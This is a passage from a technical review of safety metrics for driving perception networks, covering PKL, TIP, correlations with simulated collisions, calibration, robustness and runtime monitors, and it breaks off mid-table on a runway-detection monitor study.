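A bigger problem for a safety metric is that PKL measures how much two plans differ, but not which one is dangerous. Suppose the crossing is empty and the planner rightly gives 90% probability to driving past, but a falsely detected pedestrian makes it give 90% to stopping instead. The divergence is 1.76, the same as for the missed pedestrian.

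### Easy scenes and quiet nights

Later in 2020, the teams behind nuScenes and PKL used PKL to score every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) reports that PKL and mAP ranked the entries in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Among entries with an mAP above 0.45, the correlation was only 0.47, so the two scores usually separate poor detectors from good ones in the same way but often rank the good ones differently.

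They looked more closely at two lidar detectors, MEGVII and Noah, and the camera detector MonoDIS. Each cell gives the median PKL and then mAP:

| Frames | MEGVII | Noah | MonoDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,008 | 0.77, 0.53 | 0.65, 0.65 | 1.79, 0.30 |
| Ego vehicle standing still | 0.13, 0.49 | 0.14, 0.62 | 0.53, 0.37 |
| Moving at up to 2 m/s | 1.35, 0.51 | 1.15, 0.65 | 3.38, 0.36 |
| Moving at 10 to 12 m/s | 0.37, 0.58 | 0.26, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.30 |
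| Rain | 1.12, 0.42 | 0.98, 0.56 | 2.52, 0.28 |
| Night | 0.30, 0.37 | 0.25, 0.39 | 1.22, 0.08 |

When the vehicle is stationary, MEGVII and Noah have almost the same PKL, although Noah's mAP is 13 points higher. The vehicle's plan is usually to stay put, so better detection changes the plan little. PKL is worst when the vehicle is creeping, probably because small differences in the scene determine whether it pulls away. PKL is much better at 10 to 12 m/s, even though a mistake at that speed would do far more harm.

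MonoDIS detects almost nothing at night, with an mAP of 0.08, yet its PKL at night is better than its average. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because there are fewer objects at night, especially pedestrians, which makes planning easier. A developer can therefore use PKL to compare detectors on the same frames, but a lower PKL at night isn't evidence that a detector is safer in the dark.

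Unlike AP, PKL needs a fixed confidence threshold. For Noah, sending every car detection to the planner gave a median PKL of 2.02. A threshold of 0.5 lowered it to 0.64, while a threshold of 0.9 raised it to 3.60 because the planner then missed too many cars. The threshold with the best F1 score gave 0.65, so in this case an engineer could find a good setting without running the planner.

Guo and colleagues use the median because a few frames can have very large values. In the crossing example, if the planner assigned a probability of 99.9% instead of 90% to driving past the missed pedestrian, the divergence would rise from 1.76 to 5.89. But the frames with the largest values matter most for safety, and a detector could do far worse on its worst tenth of frames without changing its median.

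The extreme values also show how weakly PKL is related to harm. A detector that reports no objects, so that the vehicle would drive without detecting any obstacles, has a mean PKL of about 55 on the validation set. PKL was much higher, at 199, when Guo and colleagues surrounded the vehicle with five phantom cars 3 m away, which would probably just make it stay still.

They also proposed giving the planner a destination. Without one, part of the planner's uncertainty at an intersection may be about whether to turn left or right, which has nothing to do with the detected objects.

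### From a changed path to its cost

Li and Yang, who worked at the autonomous driving company QCraft, objected that the size of a change in behaviour is a poor measure of how much harm it does. In one of their examples, a phantom traffic cone makes the vehicle take a long but harmless detour. In another, a position error makes it swerve only slightly and hit a real cone. The detour would score worse on a metric that compares paths.

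Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, look at how the planner values its options instead. Their method, TIP, needs a planner that assigns each possible action a utility, a number that combines safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected utility. If $a^*$ is the best action given the true scene $p$, and the detector delivers the scene $q$, the TIP score is

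$$TIP = \min_a\Bigl(\bigl[EU_q(a^*) - EU_q(a)\bigr] - \bigl[EU_p(a^*) - EU_p(a)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

$EU$ is the expected utility. Each bracket is the planner's preference for $a^*$ over another action $a$, first with the detected objects and then with the true ones. The score is the largest loss of this preference among all the actions considered, and the best possible score is 0.

In the paper's worked example, a vehicle 2 m wide approaches a cone on a 6 m road. It can brake hard, which always has a utility of −5, or carry on, which has a utility of −10 if it hits the cone and 0 if it doesn't. The cone stands 2 to 3 m to the left of the vehicle's centre line, so carrying on is better by 5. The detector places the cone 0 to 1 m to the left, so carrying on appears worse by 5, and the preference has changed by −10. If the detector had placed the cone 2 to 3 m to the right, a much larger position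 error, the preference would not have changed and the score would be 0.

TIP can also detect a close call. If phantoms on both sides of the vehicle leave a gap just wide enough to drive through, the planned path stays the same and PKL may be close to 0, but driving through the gap is now a much less valuable option. In one real recording, a phantom caused deceleration to change at a rate of 76 m/s³, compared with a usual comfort limit of about 1 m/s³, but the PKL score was mild.

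Yet TIP has the same symmetry as PKL when an error reverses the decision. If the utility of hitting the cone is changed to −100, two opposite mistakes produce the same change. When the cone is at the side but the detector puts it in the path, carrying on goes from 5 better than braking to 95 worse, a change of −100. When the cone is in the path but the detector puts it at the side, braking goes from 95 better than carrying on to 5 worse, also a change of −100. But the first mistake causes a needless hard stop, a loss of 5, while the second causes a collision that braking would have avoided, a loss of 95. A safety score would have to use those losses, calculated in the true scene. It would miss close calls, so an evaluator might reasonably want both TIP and a score of this kind.

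Li and Yang also tested how the planner affects the scores. They drove a simulated vehicle at 14 m/s towards a stationary obstacle that the detector missed. For a comfort-oriented planner that needs about 30 m to stop, TIP rated a miss at 30 m as worse than one at 20 m, because the vehicle would have hit the nearer obstacle even if the detector had found it. PKL rated the nearer miss as worse. TIP's ranking would make sense if all collisions were equally bad, but with that planner's braking limit of 4 m/s², detecting the obstacle at 20 m would still lower the impact speed from 14 to about 9 m/s.

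This kind of score always depends on the planner. Li and Yang warn that evaluators should compare scores only if they come from the same planner, and should verify the planner first. A carmaker that updates its planner would therefore have to score its detectors again.

Evidence for TIP comes from ten human drivers, who compared pairs of scenes on which the metrics disagreed, drawn from a set of 258 pairs. They agreed with TIP over NDS in 82% of cases and with TIP over PKL in 61%. People are probably good at noticing which of two errors looks more dangerous, but neither this study nor the one for PKL measured whether cars crash less when their detectors score better.

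### Does object criticality improve the plan?

Researchers have also used PKL to evaluate other safety metrics. Ceccarelli and Montecchi used it in their experiment on ten nuScenes sequences, in which removing low-criticality detections improved the planned path. The improvement was large for the lidar detector REG, whose mean PKL fell from 79.0 to 43.8, but small for the camera detector FCOS3D, whose mean fell from 4.10 to 4.08.

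Part of any improvement comes from how they chose the threshold. They tried several criticality thresholds on the ten sequences and kept the best. Since a threshold of 0 removes nothing, the best result could not be worse than the original. A fair test would choose the threshold on some sequences and measure the effect on others.

REG's results before filtering are also suspicious. Its average precision (AP) of 0.45 is well above FCOS3D's 0.32, but its mean PKL of 79.0 is worse than the 55 of a detector that outputs no detections. The cause could be phantom detections close to the vehicle, or a mistake in converting REG's boxes for the planner. If it was a conversion mistake, filtering would help by removing badly converted boxes. Ceccarelli and Montecchi attribute the gap between the detectors to PKL's use of size, heading and speed, which have little effect on AP. They also point out that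 PKL does not measure whether a path is safe, since even a small deviation can lead to a collision.

### Offline scores against simulated collisions

The direct way to judge an offline score is to let vehicles drive with different detectors and count the collisions. Schreier and colleagues did this with their 16 lidar detectors. With each detector, a simulated vehicle drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in six towns, and PlanT, a neural planner, chose its path. They recorded collisions and CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for collisions and traffic violations.

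They also tested two planner-based scores. They ran PlanT on the true objects and on the tracked detections, then measured the distance between the two sets of waypoints. One score averages this distance over all waypoints, and the other uses only the last waypoint. Both scores follow the same idea as PKL but compare two single paths, so the results do not apply directly to PKL.

Liao and colleagues made a similar comparison for USC, their score for boxes that cover the whole object and do not lie too far away. The first version of their paper, in 2022, had no collision test, and Liao and colleagues wrote there that the benefit for the whole system remained to be investigated. The later closed-loop test gave the figures in the last column below. All values are absolute correlations across detectors, where 1 means that the score and the outcome lie on a straight line:

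| Score | Schreier: driving score | Schreier: collisions | Liao: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP or mAP | 0.805 | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 | |
| AP weighted by inverse distance | below 0.805 | 0.955 | |
| Planner displacement, average | 0.784 | 0.770 | |
| Planner displacement, last waypoint | 0.703 | 0.653 | |
| mAUSC (mean USC score) | | | 0.814 |
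| NDS-USC | | | 0.925 |

Plain accuracy did well in the first study, even though earlier work cited by Schreier and colleagues had found little or no correlation between offline prediction accuracy and closed-loop driving performance for agents in the CARLA and nuPlan simulators.

Weighting objects by inverse distance raised the correlation with collisions to 0.955, which supports the idea behind criticality. Schreier and colleagues suspect that many collisions happen when the detector misses something directly in front of the vehicle. But the same weighting lowered the correlation with the driving score, because it favours detectors that make the vehicle drive defensively and complete less of the route. Reports of collision counts should therefore always include the distance driven.

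The planner-based scores did worst on collisions, despite the advantage that the same planner produced the scores and drove the vehicle. Averaging may be the cause. If a missed pedestrian changes the plan for one second of a three-minute drive, the average displacement for the route barely changes. A harmless detour around an object that isn't there can easily outweigh the missed pedestrian's effect on the average. On the driving score, which needless stops also lower, average displacement came close to AP.

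### How much 16 detectors can show

A correlation from 16 detectors is uncertain. The usual approximation transforms the correlation $r$ with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and transforms the limits back:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The correlation for NDS is $r = 0.907$ with $n = 16$, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.97. The interval for AP is 0.74 to 0.97, so the difference of 0.004 between the two correlations is too small to rank the two metrics. The interval is 0.44 to 0.92 for average planner displacement and 0.87 to 0.98 for distance-weighted AP.

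The true uncertainty is larger because the two checkpoints of each architecture probably share many weaknesses. If each pair carried only as much information as one detector, the interval for NDS would be 0.56 to 0.98.

Overlapping intervals do not rule out that distance-weighted AP is better than plain AP, because both scores come from the same detectors and share much of their random error. Whether the gap between 0.955 and 0.903 is significant depends on how strongly the two scores correlate with each other. Under Williams's test, a standard test for comparing two correlations from one sample, the gap would be significant at the 5% level if that correlation were 0.97, but not if it were 0.90.

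Another limit is that Schreier and colleagues calculated each detector's offline scores from logs of its own drives, so the scores came from the same scenes as the collisions. A developer who scores a network on nuScenes and then deploys it on different roads should expect a weaker link between scores and collisions.

They also used only one planner, and warn that other planners might rely on different cues. Phantoms would probably disrupt a planner more if it lacked the four-frame tracking rule, which could strengthen the correlation for scores that punish false alarms.

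The 2026 article gives the USC study's coefficients but not the number of detectors or the name of the simulator, both of which matter for interpreting the coefficients. If there were ten detectors, the interval for mAP would run from 0.12 to 0.92, and the interval for NDS-USC from 0.71 to 0.98.

NDS-USC, the average of NDS and mAUSC, reached 0.925, while NDS and mAUSC reached only 0.806 and 0.814 separately. If the two vary equally across detectors, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between them. They would then be measuring fairly different things, each of which helps to predict collisions. That would be a good reason to look at both, although the equal weighting could still be a lucky choice for this set of detectors.

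### Why plain accuracy did so much better in one study

The two studies give correlations of 0.903 and 0.699 for plain accuracy. Chance could explain the difference if the second study was small. Alternatively, the half-trained networks in the first study may have widened the range of scores, which makes a correlation stronger.

Suppose that the relation between AP and collisions stays the same, with the same scatter around it, but the spread of AP among the detectors shrinks to a fraction $k$. The correlation becomes

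$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

If the networks' scores had half the spread, the correlation of 0.903 would fall to 0.72, close to the figure in the USC study. With a tenth of the spread, it would fall to 0.21, and the correlation for distance-weighted AP would fall from 0.955 to 0.31. Neither metric would be much of a guide to collisions among networks with such similar scores. The drop from 0.93 to 0.47 among the stronger nuScenes entries fits this pattern, although Guo and colleagues compared mAP with PKL, not with collisions.

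The driving task probably matters too. The USC study simulated parking, where a vehicle moves slowly among close obstacles and can hit one if its predicted box is 30 cm too far away. On the CARLA routes, detecting an object and tracking it long enough to brake may have mattered more than getting its exact outline right.

Part of the difference may come from how strictly each score penalises position errors. Schreier and colleagues required an overlap of 70% for a match, so their AP penalised badly placed boxes. Under nuScenes rules, a box can be up to 4 m out and still earn some credit. If the USC study used those rules for mAP, its score would not have registered the errors that cause parking collisions. But Schreier and colleagues also found that matching by centre distance, with a single limit of 1 m, predicted the driving score slightly better than overlap did, with a correlation of 0.82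 against 0.80. How tight the limit is may therefore matter more than the choice between overlap and distance.

It also matters that Liao and colleagues tested their own metric, while Schreier and colleagues compared metrics that others had proposed. Repeating the comparison independently, with several planners and on both parking and street routes, would show whether NDS-USC still outperforms the other metrics.

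### From a correlation to collisions at an intersection

In 2026, Liao and colleagues used such a correlation to estimate how many collisions roadside sensors could prevent. They start with 1.5 collisions per million vehicles at an intersection that 20,000 vehicles enter each day, which gives 10.95 collisions a year. They assume that automated vehicles would halve this to 5.48, and estimate that also giving those vehicles data from roadside sensors would reduce it to 2.67.

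The last step uses a straight line. Its slope is the correlation $\rho$ between perception score and collisions, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations:

$$\Delta Col = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{Col}}{\sigma_{score}}\,\Delta score = -0.8 \times \frac{\sqrt{5.48}}{5} \times 7.5 = -2.81$$

The score is mAP, with detections matched to objects by ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU), an overlap measure that gives more weight to an object's near side. Roadside sensors raised the score by 7.5 points, and Liao and colleagues take 5 points as its typical spread. They model the number of collisions per year as a Poisson variable, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, and obtain a standard deviation of 2.34.

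That standard deviation is the wrong one for calculating the slope, because it describes how the count at one intersection varies from year to year when nothing about the vehicles changes. The correlation of 0.8 is across detectors, so the slope should be calculated from the spread of expected collisions across detectors.

This calculation is mistaken because its result depends on the time period used to count collisions, and a real safety benefit cannot. With yearly counts, the formula gives a reduction of 2.81 collisions a year. Over ten years, the intersection would have 54.8 collisions with a standard deviation of 7.4, and the formula gives a reduction of 8.9, or 0.9 a year. With monthly counts, it gives a reduction of 0.81 a month, or 9.7 a year, which is more than the 5.48 collisions a year there are to prevent.

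The same flaw produces the article's most hopeful result. With these inputs, the predicted reduction is 1.2 times the square root of the remaining collisions, so it becomes a larger share of them as their number falls, reaching 100% at 1.44 a year. Liao and colleagues conclude that roadside sensors could in principle eliminate the remaining collisions if automated vehicles had already prevented 86.8% of them. Below 1.44 a year, the formula gives a negative number of collisions.

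One of the article's sensitivity cases also contains a mistake. If automated vehicles prevent only 30% of collisions, 7.67 remain, and the formula removes 3.32 of these. The article gives 3.32 as the number left. The correct number is 4.34, so the reduction is 43%, not the published 57%.

The estimate could be much smaller with the correct standard deviation. If the standard deviation of expected collisions across detectors were 0.5 a year at this intersection, the formula would give a reduction of 0.6, leaving 4.9 collisions a year.

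Even then, the slope would not show the effect of improving a detector. Detectors with high scores may also be better at estimating speed or avoiding phantoms, and those abilities could be preventing the collisions. Adding a roadside sensor would raise the score but might not improve either ability. The correlation also comes from simulated parking and uses different scores, mAUSC and NDS-USC.

The score could also understate the true benefit, because the evaluation leaves out objects that are completely hidden from the vehicle, and seeing round a corner is one of the main reasons for installing roadside sensors. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis rests on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop simulations and long field studies. The figure of 2.67 shouldn't appear in a cost-benefit calculation until that work is done.

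### Missed braking and needless braking

Collisions are rare, and planned paths can differ without consequence. Some intermediate outcomes are easier to count, such as whether the vehicle brakes when it has to and whether it brakes hard for no reason.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses these measures to test a way of saving computation. A detector that needs little computation first processes a low-resolution camera image. The system then inserts a hypothetical object at one position after another to find where an additional object would change the planner's action. A second pass at higher resolution covers only the parts of the image that correspond to those positions and the detections that the current action depends on.

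The paper's main planner is a simple braking controller. It considers objects in a corridor extending 1.2 m either side of the vehicle's centre line and calculates the deceleration needed to stop before each one. The vehicle decelerates if this value is at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, with a stationary object ahead, these limits correspond to distances of 50 m and 14 m. If the vehicle is keeping its speed, an unseen object in the corridor would change the planner's action if it were within 50 m. If the vehicle is already decelerating, the object would have to be within 14 m to change the action. If the vehicle is already braking hard, no other object would change the action.

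Probing the planner measures an object's criticality by whether it would change the planner's decision. A car parked 3 m to the side gets no weight, whereas the criticality model of Ceccarelli and Montecchi gives it almost full weight. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb also gets no weight, because this controller does not predict that anyone will enter the corridor. The measure therefore shares any blind spots the planner has.

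Pham Cong and colleagues score the results by grouping consecutive frames into braking episodes. A required episode is a run of frames in which the labelled objects require braking, and the system misses the episode if it never brakes during it. A false episode is a run of frames in which the system brakes although no labelled object requires it. They then calculate precision and recall over episodes instead of objects.

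They also built a closed-loop test in CARLA with 155 routes, each driven three times, using a simpler method of estimating distances. The first two columns below are averages over three datasets of recordings, in per cent, and the others come from the simulator:

| Method | Braking precision | Braking recall | Missed required episodes per drive | Needless hard braking per drive | Drives with a preventable collision |
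|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 320 pixels wide | 23.9 | 72.6 | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| Whole image, 512 pixels wide | 52.3 | 64.8 | 0.35 | 3.90 | 1.7% |
| Whole image, 960 pixels wide | 55.1 | 67.9 | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |
| Guided by the planner | 64.0 | 64.8 | 0.28 | 3.07 | 0.4% |

The coarsest detector has the highest recall on recordings, but three-quarters of its braking episodes are unnecessary. It brakes so often that it catches many real hazards by accident, and a developer who looked only at missed braking would choose it. In the simulator, the same detector misses the most required braking episodes. The ranking on recordings therefore does not hold in the simulator, though the closed loop may not be the reason, because the scenes and distance estimates also differ between the two tests.

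There were too few collisions to rank the methods with confidence. In 465 drives, the four percentages correspond to about 7, 8, 5 and 2 drives with a preventable collision. The planner-guided method was significantly better than the 512-pixel detector on this measure, but not significantly better than the other two methods. Needless hard braking happened about 1,850 times with the 960-pixel detector and 1,430 times with the planner-guided method, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Counting braking errors can therefore show which network is safer after far fewer drives than counting crashes, provided that the errors do lead to crashes.

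The share of frames in which two detectors lead to the same action is a less useful measure. On nuScenes, even the coarsest detector led to the same action as the 960-pixel detector in 92.7% of frames because most frames require no braking, but the remaining 7% contain nearly everything that matters for safety.

The episode measures also ignore how late a system brakes. A system gets credit for a required episode if it brakes in any frame of it, even the last one. Suppose a vehicle at 14 m/s needs to start braking 25 m before an obstacle but starts at 10 m. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at nearly 11 m/s, and the episode still counts as a success. An evaluator could fix this by recording the impact speed for each late or missed reaction, and the speed lost for each needless one. The results would then distinguish a late reaction that leads to an impact at 2 m/s from one that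 leads to an impact at 11 m/s.

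## Measuring whether a network's errors can be noticed: confidence, robustness and monitors

A vehicle is less likely to brake too late if it gets some sign that its perception is unreliable. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian 12 m ahead with a confidence of 0.35. The planner can slow down and wait for the next frames, or check the radar. If the detector wrongly places her on the pavement with a confidence of 0.99, the vehicle has no reason to do either. A missed pedestrian is even harder to notice, because the detector outputs no box to which it could assign a low confidence. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, point out that a missed object "leaves no trace at run time".

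### Confidence that matches the error rate

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are real objects. To measure this, an evaluator sorts the boxes into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence $s_b$ with its precision $\pi_b$. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is the weighted average of the gaps:

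$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b\,|s_b - \pi_b|$$

The weight $w_b$ is normally the bin's share of all boxes. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which adds this measure to the nuScenes benchmark, uses 25 bins. Here is an invented example with 1,000 boxes and four bins:

| Average confidence | Boxes | Real objects | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
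| 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The D-ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.08. The gaps in the top and bottom bins are equal, but they cause different problems. In the top bin, 60 phantoms have a confidence of about 0.95 and could make the vehicle brake hard. In the bottom bin, the confidence is too low, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove 90 real objects.

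Calibration matters for safety because it lets engineers weigh the two kinds of error. Taylor and colleagues propose a setting $\lambda$, the number of false alarms a developer would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has a probability $p$ of being real, dropping it costs $\lambda p$ on average and keeping it costs $1 - p$. Keeping it is therefore better when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

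With a $\lambda$ of 9, the planner should receive every box that has at least a 10% chance of being real. If a detector gives a confidence of 0.05 to boxes that are real 20% of the time, applying the 10% threshold to its confidence wrongly drops all of them. To avoid that, Taylor and colleagues fit a separate model that estimates $p$ from the detector's outputs.

Calibration error covers only the boxes that a detector outputs. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians can have a D-ECE of 0 if its confidence is right for the boxes it does output. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the same weakness for LaECE, a version that also considers how well the boxes fit. Choosing a confidence threshold by calibration error can make this worse. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) found that calibration error was lowest with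 a threshold close to 1, which discards almost every box. An evaluator should therefore fix the threshold first and report recall next to the calibration error.

Engineers can improve calibration without retraining the network by adjusting its confidences to match the precision measured on separate data. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kuzucu and colleagues in which such a correction lowered LaECE from 18.5 to 10.0 in synthetic fog, though the fog still made the boxes less accurate.

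### Scores for predicted uncertainty

A detector can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidences don't show which boxes are wrong. Suppose it outputs ten boxes, seven of them correct, and gives each a confidence of 0.7. Its calibration error is 0. A second detector outputs the same boxes but gives 0.9 to the seven correct ones and 0.1 to the three wrong ones. Its calibration error is 0.1, although a confidence threshold of 0.5 would remove every wrong box and keep every correct one.

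The Brier score ranks these detectors more sensibly. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a real object and 0 for a phantom. Lower scores are better, and the first detector scores 0.21 and the second 0.01.

Some detectors also output an uncertainty for the position and size of each box. If a detector predicts a distance $\mu$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true distance is $y$, evaluators can use the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Leaving out a constant, it is

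$$\text{NLL} = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\ln \sigma^2}{2}$$

For a box that is 1 m too far away, the NLL is 47.7 if the detector gives a standard deviation of 10 cm, 0.5 if it gives 1 m and 2.3 if it gives 10 m. The confident error gets the highest penalty and is also the most dangerous, because a planner that keeps two standard deviations of extra space would add only 20 cm, compared with 2 m in the second case. mAP would be the same in all three cases, because it compares only the predicted box with the true one.

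Real detectors show the same pattern. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, added several kinds of uncertainty estimate to one camera detector and tested it on BDD100K, a dataset of road scenes. One version ran part of the network ten times with random connections switched off and measured how much the boxes varied. Another used extra output layers to predict the uncertainty directly:

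| Source of the uncertainty | mAP | PDQ | NLL of the boxes | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation over ten runs | 28.10% | 18.22% | 2,806.5 | 2.5 |
| Extra output layers | 28.54% | 33.29% | 15.3 | 15.0 |

PDQ, or Probability-based Detection Quality, is high when the class probabilities are good and boxes with large errors also have large predicted uncertainties. The two versions had almost the same mAP, but the second scored far better on PDQ and NLL. The NLL covered only boxes that overlapped a real object by more than 70%, so the first version's value of about 2,800 means it gave far too small an uncertainty even to well-placed boxes. It also ran at only 2.5 frames per second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel nearly 6 m between frames.

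Of the scores that Feng and colleagues describe, the minimum uncertainty error comes closest to measuring whether a system could notice a false detection. It is the lowest error rate at which a threshold on the predicted uncertainty can separate real detections from false ones. A score of 0.5 means the threshold does no better than guessing. Multiplying every uncertainty by the same number does not change the score, so a detector can score well even if it predicts errors of centimetres when its actual errors are metres. A planner that uses the uncertainty to decide how much space to leave could then leave too little, though a monitor with its own threshold would be unaffected.

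### Performance under weather, blur and sensor faults

Robustness is how well a network keeps its performance when the input changes. The usual test adds artificial damage, such as fog, snow, blur or sensor noise, to ordinary images. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) uses 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Its main figures are the score on clean images, $P_{clean}$, the mean score under corruption, mPC, and the ratio of the two:

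$$\text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{clean}}$$

The ratio can mislead when detectors differ in accuracy on clean images. A detector that scores 50 on clean images and 30 on damaged ones has an rPC of 60%. Another that scores 40 and 28 has a higher rPC, 70%, even though it is worse on both kinds of image.

An average can also hide a condition in which the network fails. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) therefore uses each network's lowest score across all kinds of damage. For the 61 detectors it tested, the lowest scores were very poor, mainly because of fog and some kinds of motion blur.

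The same benchmark shows that networks with similar accuracy can differ in robustness, depending largely on the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Convolutional backbones build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while transformer backbones can relate distant parts of the image directly. Detectors with either type scored about equally on clean images, but those with transformers scored clearly better on damaged ones. One convolutional backbone, ConvNeXt-B, came close to the transformers. Two detector designs, DINO and DDQ-DETR, were relatively robust with large backbones but did very poorly on damaged images with the smaller ResNet50.

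*Robust Onion* (2026) supports this for detectors that find objects from text descriptions. Detectors with similar backbones had similar robustness even when their other parts differed, with three exceptions among 23. The detector GLEE was more robust with a transformer than with a ResNet, even with identical training. Size may explain part of this, because the study's transformers ranged from 27 to 303 million parameters and the larger ones generally did better. In DetecBench, however, size was only moderately related to robustness.

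These results give developers of driving systems a reason to test several backbones, but they don't prove that a transformer will be safer. Both studies relied largely on everyday photographs, and DetecBench used only artificial damage. For segmentation, SemSegBench found a strong correlation between scores on artificially damaged images and scores in real bad weather, which makes the artificial tests more credible.

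Changes other than weather can reduce a detector's performance even more. One detector that Feng and colleagues trained on BDD100K had an mAP for cars and people of 40.6% on BDD100K and 37.1% on KITTI, but only 5.3% on a Lyft dataset.

Most robustness scores are based on mAP or pixel IoU, so they share those metrics' weaknesses as measures of safety. An evaluator could instead measure how much criticality-weighted recall falls in fog. Measuring calibration on the damaged images would also help, because a vehicle can slow down when the network's confidence falls along with its accuracy, but the vehicle gets no warning if confidence stays high.

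A drop in mAP also doesn't show how many objects a detector misses at the threshold the vehicle uses. Taylor and colleagues set a limit of 20% for the average share of objects missed by YOLOv8x, a camera detector. On real images of bad weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when one threshold was used for all conditions. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the share between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, on BDD100K, meeting the limit resulted in 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which a planner could hardly use. Separate thresholds also work only if the vehicle can identify the weather, and the researchers' camera-based estimators could not reliably tell fog from other conditions.

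### The smallest change that flips an output

Another way to measure robustness is to find the smallest change $\delta$ to an input $x$ that changes the output of the network $f$:

$$r(x) = \min\bigl\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\bigr\}$$

Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian with confidence 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5. If changing all pixels by up to one brightness level can lower the confidence by at most 0.02, removing her from the planner's input takes a change of at least five levels.

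Calculating such a limit for a large network is difficult, so researchers usually search for a harmful change instead. If they find a harmful change of four brightness levels, the smallest harmful change is no larger than four, but if they find nothing, a better search might still succeed. SemSegBench and DetecBench fix the maximum change and measure how far the score falls. When each pixel could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, almost all the segmentation networks failed completely. Among detectors, accuracy on clean images was not correlated with resistance to these attacks.

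This test is most relevant if someone could tamper with the camera signal. Ordinary rain or dirt is unlikely to produce the most harmful pattern of small changes, so a network that fails the test may still work well in bad weather. Heavy fog changes an image far more than the test allows, so passing is little evidence that the network will work in fog. The size of the change needed to flip an output also doesn't measure the consequences of the flip.

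### Scoring a network together with its monitor

A runtime monitor rejects outputs that appear untrustworthy, so the vehicle can use another sensor or slow down. Some monitors check the input for unusual brightness or contrast, and others check the network's internal values. A monitor can also catch some missed objects, for example when the network detects a pedestrian in one frame but not in the next.

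Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, defined three metrics for the combination of a network $f$ and its monitor $m$. They start from two values for each output: the safety return $R^S$, which measures how safe the situation is afterwards, and the mission return $R^M$, which measures progress on the task. With $f^*$ for a perfect network, the averages over the test inputs are

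$$SG = \overline{R^S_{f,m} - R^S_f} \qquad RH = \overline{R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{f,m}} \qquad AC = \overline{R^M_f - R^M_{f,m}}$$

Safety gain (SG) is the danger that the monitor removes, and residual hazard (RH) is the danger that remains. Availability cost (AC) is the progress lost because of the monitor. In the simplest version, every error is equally dangerous and every rejection is safe. SG is then the share of inputs on which the monitor rejects an error, RH the share on which it accepts an error, and AC the share on which it rejects a correct output. An evaluator still has to define what counts as a dangerous error. In segmentation, the pixel-cluster procedure of Cheng and colleagues could be used for this.

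Suppose developers test two networks, each with its own monitor, on 1,000 inputs:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 50 | 30 |
| Errors that the monitor stops | 40 | 10 |
| Dangerous errors that remain | 10 | 20 |
| Correct outputs that the monitor rejects | 95 | 10 |
| Safety gain | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Residual hazard | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Availability cost | 0.095 | 0.010 |

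Network A makes more errors than network B, but half as many get past its monitor. A developer who compared the networks without their monitors would choose B. Comparing safety gains would also be a mistake, because a monitor can stop more errors when its network makes more. A network with 200 errors and a monitor that stops 150 would have a safety gain of 0.150, but its residual hazard would be 0.050, the worst of the three.

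A's monitor rejects 85 more correct outputs than B's, or 8.5 for each additional dangerous error avoided. B's monitor might stop more errors if developers made it equally strict, so a fair comparison would set both monitors to reduce availability by the same amount. The test is also small. If the remaining errors are independent, the difference of 10 is only 1.8 times the random variation, and proving a very low failure rate would take far more inputs.

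### Monitors on a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested these metrics on a camera system that finds the runway during landing. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. They counted an output as wrong if it missed a runway or included a false detection, and required 70% overlap for a match.

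One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the normal range for a landing. Another checked four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation. The last compared internal values of the network with those recorded during correct detections. The last two columns below follow from the published metrics:

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Outputs rejected | Errors among accepted outputs |
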